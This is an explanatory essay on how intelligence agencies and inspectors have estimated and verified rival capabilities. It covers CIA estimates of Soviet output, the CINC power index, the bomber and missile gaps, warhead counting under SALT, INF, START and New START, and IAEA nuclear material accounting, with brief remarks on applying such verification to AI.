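The CIA reconstructed the Soviet national accounts sector by sector from fragments of data in handbooks, journals and newspapers. To compare Soviet output with the American economy, its economists worked out how many rubles it took to buy what a dollar bought, for thousands of goods and services. They also bought Soviet products and asked American manufacturers to value them.

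Quality was the hardest factor to adjust for. In 1967 the CIA economist Gertrude Schroeder, while posted to the embassy in Moscow, went shopping disguised as a Soviet citizen. The experience convinced her that the agency's comparisons overstated Soviet living standards far more than she had thought. The CIA lowered some of its ratios to account for poor quality, but still described its comparisons as an upper limit.

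The choice of currency mattered even more for the whole economy than for defence. According to one CIA study, Soviet output in 1955 was 27 per cent of American output in rubles and 53 per cent in dollars. Both figures were legitimate. Roughly, the dollar figure compared how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the ruble figure how well each could produce the American mix. Each country was better at producing its own mix, so the dollar figure was higher. The CIA usually published the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which in this case was 38 per cent. Millar's committee considered these averages meaningless. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, recommended in *Soviet Economy* (1991) that the CIA give a range. It later closed the recommendation as not implemented because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

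The CIA put Soviet output at 55 per cent of the American level in 1983. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who wanted to abolish the agency, later charged that the Soviet economy was only a third as large as the CIA had estimated. Trachtenberg (2018) argues in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* that the estimates were probably too high, but not by nearly that much, because so poor a country could never have built the Soviet armed forces. If the CIA was roughly right that defence took 15 per cent of the economy it had estimated, the same forces would have taken 45 per cent of an economy a third that size.

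Specialists disagreed over a narrower range. Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation, thought Soviet output was at most 30 per cent of the American level, and gave the CIA a "strong C" for accuracy. Noren, defending work he had taken part in, doubted that realistic corrections would bring the figure below 40 per cent.

The CIA did better on the direction of the economy than on its size. An analyst who overstates output by the same proportion every year will still get the growth rate right. The agency reported a sharp slowdown as early as January 1964, and President Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to tell America's allies. Trachtenberg's 2014 draft of the same article shows that the CIA cut its estimate of annual growth for 1951 to 1955 from 6.8 per cent in a 1967 report to 5.5 per cent in 1982 and 4.9 per cent in 1990. The 1982 and 1990 versions both showed growth falling after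 the 1960s, and the 1990 version put it at 1.8 per cent a year in the early 1980s. Wolf thought even these lower rates were at least two percentage points too high.

Predictions about particular industries were less reliable. In March 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet oil production would peak by the early 1980s at 550 to 600 million tonnes a year and then fall sharply. Production reached 616 million tonnes in 1983, dipped, and climbed to 624 million in 1987. The agency correctly identified the industry's problems, including water seeping into the wells. But it underestimated the oil reserves and did not expect the Soviet government to divert so much money to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan.

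Experts still disagree about whether these estimates warned American leaders of the Soviet collapse. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under President Carter, told Congress in 1979 that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give", but wrote in 1991 that neither he nor his analysts had ever reached that conclusion. Marshall and Shulsky (2018), in *Assessing Sustainability of Command Economies and Totalitarian Regimes*, argue that complex methods can make poor and perhaps manipulated data look objective and precise, and that the CIA's numbers conveyed no sense of crisis. Trachtenberg considers the estimates a vague but valuable guide to the future.

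Long compares the two accounts and finds them closer than they look, and the record of what presidents read supports him. In 1977 an adviser wrote that economic problems might begin to affect Soviet foreign policy, and Carter noted in the margin that this "may be most important of all". But analysts could not tell from the growth rate what Soviet leaders would do about it. In July 1984, eight months before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the CIA correctly expected growth of 2 per cent or less, but thought this unlikely to produce widespread unrest or leaders with very different foreign policy aims by 1990.

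### Adding everything into one score

Scholars have gone further and tried to combine industry, population and armed forces into a single measure of national power. The best known is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientist David Singer and colleagues introduced in 1972 to study the causes of war. It takes a state's share of the world total for six things and averages them:

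CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

Two imaginary states show how this works. The figures are percentages of the world total.

| Component | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 5 | 21 |
| Urban population | 6 | 20 |
| Iron and steel | 12 | 14 |
| Energy | 24 | 12 |
| Military spending | 33 | 5 |
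| Military personnel | 7 | 16 |
| **CINC (average)** | **14.5** | **14.7** |

State B scores slightly higher on the index, although State A spends more than six times as much on its armed forces. Three of the six components are counts of people, which favours populous countries, and none directly measures advanced technology.

The real index has produced results of this kind. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, point out that it ranks China above the United States from 1995 onwards and grossly exaggerated Soviet strength before 1990. They attribute the Soviet error to the huge share of resources that went to the military. A state's score can also change just because other countries join or leave the list.

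The date on which China caught up with the United States depends on the formula used. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) puts it in 1995. GDP adjusted for differences in prices puts it in about 2015, and subtracting the income that people need for subsistence gives a similar date. Another formula, which multiplies GDP by a measure of how effectively a government raises taxes and of how long its people live, has China approaching parity in about 2019. GDP at market exchange rates still put the United States ahead.

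Fisunoglu and colleagues choose among these indices partly by how well they match what most observers believe. They note that few people would accept that China passed the United States in 1995 and now dominates world politics. This is a sensible way to catch gross errors, but if scholars reject any formula whose results surprise them, they cannot use it to correct their beliefs, as the Allies used serial numbers to correct theirs about German tanks. The Allies could also eventually compare their estimates with factory records, whereas no such record exists for national power.

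Chinese researchers have built their own indices of "comprehensive national power" since the 1980s. Institutes such as the Academy of Military Science and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences added harder-to-measure factors, including diplomacy and the quality of government, to economic and military ones. This addresses the complaint that CINC is too narrow, but the results depend more on the judgement of whoever assigns the scores and weights. Different institutes have ranked the same countries differently.

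Kitchen rejects the idea of a single score. Adding things up requires a common unit, and there is none for soldiers, steel and diplomatic skill. The lack of one would matter less if states could easily convert one kind of power into another, as they can exchange currencies, but mostly they can't. The weights in any index are therefore arbitrary. Defenders of CINC reply that changing the weights makes no meaningful difference to the results. That may be true when one state is far ahead on most components, but not in a close contest. If military spending counted twice in the example above, State A would lead by 17 to 13.

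A score can also distort policy, because officials may start trying to improve the number. Kitchen gives the example of the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead as a main measure of progress. Kitchen compares this to people who buy a fitness tracker and then think about their health only as a number of steps.

Indices can still be useful in historical research. CINC applies the same transparent rule to every country and year, so scholars can look for broad patterns, such as whether wars are more common between states of similar strength. Kitchen accepts this use and objects mainly when governments treat the scores as a guide to what a state can do. Kitchen also accepts that statistics can accurately describe a specific capability, and that adding measures together works fairly well within economics, finance and technology, where most things have a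 price. It works less well for armed forces, because the value of a submarine relative to a tank depends on the war one expects to fight. For such questions Kitchen recommends war games and similar exercises, in which participants have to decide what they would use and what they would give up to use it.

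## How were missiles, bombers and warheads counted?

In practice, the United States and the Soviet Union could strike each other with nuclear weapons only by using long-range bombers, intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) or missile-carrying submarines. These machines were large, expensive and few enough to count, so judging a rival's nuclear strength looked simpler than judging its economy. In the 1950s American intelligence tried to count them without Soviet help and twice made forecasts that were several times too high. From 1972 the two governments agreed on what to count and, over successive treaties, on how each could check the other's numbers.

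### The bomber gap

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force displayed the Bison, a new four-engined jet bomber. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an introduction to a set of declassified estimates, explains how foreign observers overcounted it. The same ten aircraft apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, so observers believed they had seen at least 20. Some of any air force's bombers are always under repair, so analysts assumed that the Soviet Union owned up to 40, when it had probably built only ten.

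American intelligence agencies pooled their judgements in National Intelligence Estimates. A 1954 estimate projected about 100 Soviet heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956, another projected 400 Bison jet bombers and 300 propeller-driven Bears by the same date. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

The estimators of 1956 knew they had little evidence, and wrote that they could not forecast the size of the Soviet bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us". Instead they reasoned from what they thought Soviet leaders needed. They expected the leaders to build many bombers because they would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and would have to rely mainly on aircraft until missiles were ready. The estimators also warned that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it had decided to do by the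 late 1950s.

From 1956 the CIA photographed Soviet territory from U-2 aircraft, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. With these photographs and better analysis, the agencies had brought their bomber forecasts close to reality by 1958.

### The missile gap

By then a second scare had begun. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and that autumn it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975) report in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, that a CIA paper treated his claim as fact that June.

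Other evidence pointed to a slower programme. The United States could detect Soviet missile tests, and a panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 of them between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that this was not a crash programme, but the estimators still had to forecast the number of missiles. They based their range on possible factory output, assuming one plant for the low figures and two for the high ones. The Air Force thought the totals for later years were too low and supplied its own.

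| Date | Launchers actually deployed | Agreed forecast (February 1960) | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Nobody had yet found an operational Soviet launch site. In the spring of 1960 a working group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts asked American missile contractors what it took to deploy a large force, and calculated that 500 Soviet missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They saw no sign of such an effort. The Air Force believed American intelligence was missing the evidence. The U-2 had never flown over large parts of the Soviet Union, so neither the CIA nor the Air Force could prove its case. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences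 shot down a U-2, and the flights ended.

The next estimate, in August 1960, carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have 200 ICBMs in mid-1963, the director of the CIA expected 400 and the Air Force expected 700. Parkinson and Potter observe that the footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat.

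Later that month, the CIA recovered the first usable film from Corona, a satellite that photographed the Soviet Union and dropped its film back to earth in a capsule. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In December a Corona satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

Two other sources helped explain why there were so few missiles. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people, including the head of the Soviet missile forces. American analysts inferred this from an unusual number of flights into the area, a three-month halt in testing and reports from agents. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed.

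The Soviet Union deployed only a handful of SS-6s, its first ICBM, because the missile was huge and its super-cold fuel could not stay in it for long. Soviet leaders waited for a smaller missile, the SS-7, which was the one that had exploded. The analysts had seen the Soviet Union test the SS-6 repeatedly and had reasonably but wrongly expected wide deployment.

In June 1961 the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. In September, with more satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Later analysis found that there were four in mid-1961, less than half the low end of the September estimate.

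Better raw information alone would not have made the estimates accurate. British analysts worked from much the same intelligence and came closer on Soviet ICBMs, but did poorly on medium-range missiles. They started from different assumptions about what the Soviet Union wanted.

### Forecasts after Corona

Once satellites passed over regularly, near-term forecasts became much more precise. A 1963 estimate, reprinted by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force in mid-1964 at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers. But according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies' forecasts for several years ahead underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as earlier forecasts had overestimated them. The error was smaller in percentage terms because the force was much bigger by then.

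In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the American nuclear strategist Wohlstetter tested the popular belief that the Pentagon invariably exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared 51 long-range forecasts from the defence secretary's annual statements with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Each forecast had a low and a high figure. The high figure reached the true number only nine times, and the midpoint exceeded it only twice.

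| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Low figure ÷ actual | Midpoint ÷ actual | High figure ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

These averages make the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the launchers were already built or under construction when the forecasters were writing. Suppose a state has 600 launchers built or under construction, an analyst predicts 800, and the state ends up with 1,200. The forecast is two-thirds of the true total, but the analyst predicted only 200 of the 600 launchers that the state added, or one-third. Wohlstetter found that the actual increase in ICBMs was on average three times the midpoint of the forecast increases.

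Forecasters did far better with launchers that the Soviet Union had already begun to build. Their estimates of how many it would finish by a given date were within about 3 per cent on average. An ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to build and a submarine launcher about two and a half years, so satellites gave that much warning. But satellites could not show what Soviet leaders would decide to start next. In April 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw "no indication" that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as America's. The number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers then rose from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967.

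Wohlstetter's sample begins after the missile gap had closed and covers a single long build-up, so the 51 forecasts repeat much the same mistake. They refute the claim that American intelligence invariably overestimated Soviet forces, but they don't show that it usually underestimated them, and Wohlstetter did not claim that it did. Wohlstetter also noted that the missile gap concerned only ICBMs. During the same years the agencies greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles the Soviet Union was aiming at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out.

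In the 1970s the forecasts became too high again, this time about how fast the Soviet Union would modernise. The CIA's own reviews of its record, which Garthoff reprinted in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, show the error. In 1975 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to replace more than 90 per cent of its long-range missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced 56 per cent. Every estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated the pace of modernisation, partly because analysts had taken the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to the future. This record fits Wohlstetter's earlier suggestion that forecasters caught in one error tend to swing to the opposite one.

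Some of the successes were lucky. In the mid-1970s the agencies correctly forecast the total number of Soviet warheads because two errors offset each other. They expected about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviet Union deployed, but they also expected the Soviet Union to bring new missiles into service much faster than it did. CIA's *Watching the Bear* adds that estimators hardly ever considered that Soviet plans might be partly a response to American ones.

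### Silos and submarine tubes

In the 1970s the agencies accurately forecast the total number of Soviet missile launchers and bombers, because the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a limit on that total and analysts assumed the Soviets would keep to it. A treaty could therefore improve estimates before any inspections took place.

The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July of that year, and limited launchers on submarines. Under Article V, reprinted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I*, each country would check the other with its own "national technical means", such as satellites and other sensors, rather than with inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with these systems or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. The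 Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, thus accepted observation by American satellites.

The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. A spare missile can be stored in any large shed, but a silo is a deep concrete hole that takes many months to build and can't be moved. A submarine's missile tubes are visible when the submarine is in port or under construction. The negotiators also had to decide which launchers to count. The 1979 treaty, SALT II, defined an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern United States and the north-western Soviet Union (Federation of American Scientists, *SALT II Treaty*).

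A photograph of a silo doesn't always show what the silo is for. Soon after the 1972 agreement, the United States noticed the Soviet Union digging silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet government replied that they were protected launch-control posts, and American analysts came to accept this. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still lists the silos first among alleged Soviet violations.

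More seriously, the count of launchers soon became a poor proxy for striking power. In the 1970s both countries deployed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. A country that replaced 100 single-warhead missiles with ten-warhead missiles in the same silos would go from 100 warheads to 1,000 without adding any launchers. As *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) points out, the 1972 agreement did not restrict MIRVs, and they were central to the Soviet build-up that followed. The CIA's reviewers admitted in 1976 that nobody had expected the Soviet Union to fit much larger missiles into silos of the same diameter.

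Satellite images could not show what was inside a missile's nose cone, but radars and other sensors could track test flights and detect how many objects a missile released. SALT II, which never formally took effect, therefore based its counting rule on flight tests. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

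The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, and for the first time the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side made "baseline" inspections to check the other's declaration. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, American teams carried out 114 of these inspections, covering 129 Soviet sites. Seventy-nine of the sites were missile bases, and the rest included storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. Soviet teams made 31 inspections at 21 American sites.

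Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes how crews blew up some missiles and burned their stages, and cut others in half. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Other inspectors confirmed that closed bases had stopped operating, and each side could make a limited number of visits at short notice.

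These visits could not rule out new production, so each side stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. Inspectors at the gate could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, without entering the factory or seeing how it worked. The Soviets also agreed to open the roofs of shelters for long-range mobile missiles so that American satellites could photograph the inside.

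Inspections under the INF Treaty ran for 13 years and ended in 2001. The treaty's total ban made the inspectors' work easier, because any missile of a banned type found after the deadline for eliminating it was a violation. If a treaty allows 500 missiles of some type, a photograph of one doesn't prove a violation, since it may be one of the 500. Baker notes that the two governments accepted inspections of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty before they accepted them for long-range ones, where more was at stake.

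The treaty did not require either country to destroy any nuclear warheads. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and the guidance system.

### From types of missile to individual missiles

START, signed in 1991, allowed each side some missiles, so inspectors had to keep track of them. The parties exchanged detailed data on the number, location and technical features of their weapons, and notified each other of changes. There were a dozen kinds of inspection, including visits to check the data, count warheads on missiles and watch weapons being eliminated. The inspectors at Votkinsk stayed on to monitor mobile ICBMs.

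START also required the two sides to exchange recordings of telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight. These include its acceleration and how quickly it burns fuel. The other side can use them to work out how heavy a load the missile lifts and whether it has practised releasing more warheads than its owner has declared. The Soviet Union had encrypted some of these signals in the 1970s, but START banned encryption, with a few exceptions.

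The treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. If the number for a type was ten, every missile of that type counted as ten warheads, even if its owner had loaded only six. This made checking easier because inspectors only had to confirm that no missile carried more than its assigned number. But as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes, the total was not necessarily the number of warheads actually loaded.

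When the Soviet Union broke up, its long-range nuclear weapons were based in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *START and INF treaty inspections* (2012) reports that all four gained the right to inspect American sites under START and took part in some inspections, though Russia conducted most of them.

New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each side declared how many warheads were on every deployed missile and gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier, which was a permanent serial number. START had used such identifiers only for mobile ICBMs. Allied analysts in the Second World War had to find and decode German serial numbers, but Russia and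 the United States gave each other lists of theirs. Inspectors could compare the number on a missile with the list, so a country could not easily show the same missile at two bases.

Inspectors checked warhead numbers by travelling to a missile or submarine base at short notice and choosing one missile. The hosts opened its front to show the warheads under covers, which hid their design but not their number. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites. Like the tank inspections in Europe, these checks were better at exposing widespread cheating than a few false entries. Ten random checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding extra warheads if a tenth of a country's missiles carried them, but only about 10 per cent if one in a hundred did.

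Under New START, the United States and Russia also exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year and a full set of data, roughly 100 pages long, every six months, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*.

### One bomber, one warhead

New START used a much cruder rule for bombers, counting each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. The draft of START had already applied this rule to bombers without long-range cruise missiles. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so an actual count would have been zero. Counting every weapon a bomber could carry would have used up much of the limit, and the negotiators settled on one per bomber.

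Suppose a country has 640 deployed missiles carrying 1,490 warheads, and 60 deployed bombers. Each bomber counts as one warhead, so the country has 700 missiles and bombers and 1,490 + 60 = 1,550 warheads, which exactly meets both limits. But an American B-2 bomber can carry 16 nuclear bombs. If each of the 60 bombers took off with 16, the country could deliver 1,490 + (60 × 16) = 2,450 warheads, 58 per cent more than the limit, without breaking the treaty. The total also didn't measure explosive power, since a 100-kiloton warhead and a 1,000-kiloton one each counted as one.

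The negotiators counted bombers lightly to encourage both countries to rely on them. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and their crews can be called back, so they are less suited to a surprise attack than missiles.

### Warheads in storage

No treaty between the United States and Russia has limited or verified the warheads they keep in storage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, puts the world's total number of warheads at roughly 12,000. New START limited the two countries to a combined 3,100 deployed warheads. The rest included reserve warheads, short-range weapons, retired warheads awaiting dismantlement and the arsenals of other states.

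Stored warheads are hard to count because they are small. A satellite can photograph a bunker but cannot show how many weapons are inside, and a truck can move several overnight. To verify a count, each government would first have to declare every warhead and its location, and neither has been willing to tell the other where all its reserves are. Even if they did, the lists might be incomplete. The Allies had this problem in the 1920s, when they could count the rifles Germany handed over but didn't know how many it had started with.

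Inspectors would also have to confirm that a container held a real warhead and not a dummy. Radiation measurements detailed enough to prove this could reveal how the weapon was built. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear.

The US and Russian armed forces also wanted to keep warheads in reserve. A country with spare warheads in storage can add them to partly loaded missiles if relations worsen. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that a new treaty, START III, should include measures to make warhead stocks more transparent and to destroy some warheads, but the two countries never concluded it. New START therefore let each country confirm how many warheads were on the other's missiles, but it did not prevent a country from loading stored warheads into empty places on its missiles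 to exceed the treaty's limits.

### Scoring 31 agreements

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure how strictly different treaties provide for checking. They used a database of 31 arms control agreements at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, part of Uppsala University in Sweden, and gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100. The score combines six variables:

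- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the greatest weight, at 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5.

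| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that could kill very large numbers of people but has no negotiated verification system. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains such cases better than danger does. In their view, the American-Soviet treaties scored highest because both sides were equally motivated and able to demand strict checks from each other. For AI, they expect reporting duties and checks triggered by set conditions to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training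 data.

Symmetry plausibly explains the top three agreements, but these all involve the same two countries. It does not explain the fourth, the 2015 deal, because inspectors checked only Iran, which had no right to inspect the United States or the other powers. Pressure from stronger states seems a better explanation for that deal.

The scores are best read as a rough ordering. Wan and colleagues produced them at a two-day research event in April 2026, and their online tool lets users change the weights. As with any index of national power, the results depend on the weights, and the five-point gap between START and the INF Treaty might disappear under different ones. The scores also describe what a treaty provides for, not how well the checks worked or how much they left out. New START comes second even though nobody could inspect stored warheads under it and inspections had stopped years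 before it expired.

### After New START

The two countries suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and the exchange of data also broke down. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but the United States could not check this on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

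New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one instead. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that no negotiations were under way that month and that, for the first time in decades, no legally binding limits applied to the American or Russian arsenals. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the failure to extend the limits mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up.

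The expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites and other national technical means, and closed the commission where the two sides settled disputes. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told the Council on Foreign Relations for *Nukes Without Limits* that the commission had been "all-important" and that both countries had spent years with their deployments "laid bare to the other side".

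The United States and Russia can still use satellites to count each other's silos, submarines and bombers, as they could in 1972, but not the warheads on each missile. If a country has 300 missiles that can each carry between three and eight warheads, its rival knows only that the total is between 900 and 2,400. Under New START, the rival would have received a declared figure for each missile and could have sent inspectors to check a sample.

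## How do inspectors account for nuclear material and look for what was hidden?

A state without nuclear weapons has no warheads to count, so inspectors track the material it would need to make them, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants extract it from the used fuel.

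Both materials also have civilian uses. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all states without nuclear weapons promised not to build any. They also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns against confusing safeguards with arms control between rivals, because they are meant to check whether a state's civilian nuclear industry really is civilian.

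### Keeping the books

Safeguards are a form of bookkeeping. Each state declares its nuclear material, and plant operators record everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors audit the records, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator measures everything on hand and compares it with the books:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

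If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 580 kg, then 20 kg is unaccounted for.

At an ordinary power reactor the balance should be zero, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count one by one (as some researchers propose to do with AI chips). Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because some material sticks to the equipment or ends up in waste, and every measurement has an error. The balance can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

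Inspectors therefore need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the IAEA's goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss.

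| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

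The times for making bomb parts assume that the state has already built the factories and tested the rest of the bomb. Such a state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts before the next monthly check.

### How large a loss can accounting detect?

Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, notes that measurements of nuclear material are often no more accurate than about 1 per cent. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

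Inspectors have to choose how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, an alarm set at 132 kg (1.645 × 80) will go off about 5 per cent of the time when no material is missing.

A real loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must be larger by another 1.645 × 80 kg:

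Detectable loss = 2 × 1.645 × 80 = 3.29 × 80 ≈ 263 kg

That is enough for about 33 bombs. If someone took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, hardly more than if nothing had been taken.

Marvin Miller, a researcher at MIT, made the same calculation in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant planned in Japan, and got 246 kg. The IAEA had used this formula to set a goal its inspectors could realistically meet, but apparently dropped the goal in 1991. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of plutonium fuel, suggests that dropping it may have concealed how poorly accounting worked.

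Taking inventory more often makes smaller losses detectable. If the plant did so every month, it would handle about 667 kg between inventories, and the detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three bombs' worth, and a thief could take less than that each month. Frequent inventories are also expensive, because a full one usually requires stopping the plant and emptying its equipment.

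Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. By 1994 the books of a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan were about 69 kg short. Powder had stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments for measuring it in place had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. It asked the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public. The clean-up cost $100 million and reduced the shortfall to less than 10 kg by late 1996. Even then, according to *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (1998), some accounting problems remained.

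In 2003 Japan admitted that a nearby reprocessing plant had a cumulative plutonium shortfall of 206 kg since 1977. A few months later it cut the figure to 59 kg, attributing the rest to waste and radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could have measured the waste precisely enough to support such exact figures. Nobody has produced evidence that Japan diverted any of this plutonium, but the accounts alone could not prove that it hadn't.

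Accounting has also caught a loss that other systems missed. In 2005 a pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety instruments were faulty, and the staff who kept the plutonium accounts gave the first warning. But they noticed the discrepancy only after eight months, although the goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month.

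### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors use seals and cameras as well as measurements. After measuring a container's contents, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it since. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras record what happens between visits, for example at the pools where reactors store used fuel.

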